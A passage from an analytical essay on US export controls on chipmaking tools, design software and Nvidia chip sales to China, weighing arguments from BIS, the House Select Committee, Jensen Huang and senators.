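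Localisation has also gone furthest where the technology is easiest to replace. Chinese companies have been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019, and seven years later they have at most a reported prototype, which suggests that controls do not always produce substitutes quickly. CSIS itself says the tool controls have limited China's ability to go beyond 7 nm in the near term.

The case against restricting ordinary etching machines is therefore much stronger than the case against restricting lithography. But lithography controls also guarantee Chinese companies a customer for any working machine they build, so the benefit to the United States may shrink over time.

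### Restricting design tools, or selling chips

A government could also try to restrict design itself. BIS argued for this in 2022, saying that gate-all-around transistors were essential for 3 nm and finer chips and that faster, more efficient chips would have military uses. For a few weeks in 2025, the United States went much further and required licences for all design software going to China. The House Select Committee on the CCP does not list a wider software ban among the main recommendations in its summary.

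A narrow control on software for new transistors may be a reasonable choice, because a broad ban would cost American suppliers a lot and help their Chinese rivals. The narrow control avoids most of that harm if BIS can tell which software it covers.

Jensen Huang and officials in the Trump administration have argued for selling China more chips. They say that if Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's chips, they will keep writing software for them and Huawei will have fewer customers. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia after trying Huawei's chips gives this argument some support.

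Nvidia gains from such sales. According to Faisal, it also lobbied last year, with White House support, to remove an earlier chip bill from the defence package. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks said that campaign cost $5 million. In her opening statement, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of risking national security for profit, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

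The larger problem with the argument is that the Chinese government decides how many foreign chips companies may buy. It can let in enough to help its AI companies while reserving other orders for Huawei. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Wei Shaojun said the purpose of importing chips was "to catch up better". As long as Huawei can't meet demand, an imported Nvidia chip is more likely to add to China's computing power than to replace a Huawei chip.

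American chip sales to China would hurt Huawei more if Huawei had unsold chips that customers might have bought instead. The committee supports another bill, the SCALE Act, that would tie American export limits to what China can already make in quantity. The bill is meant to stop China from importing chips it can't yet replace, but it would also limit sales to the chips that compete most directly with Huawei's.
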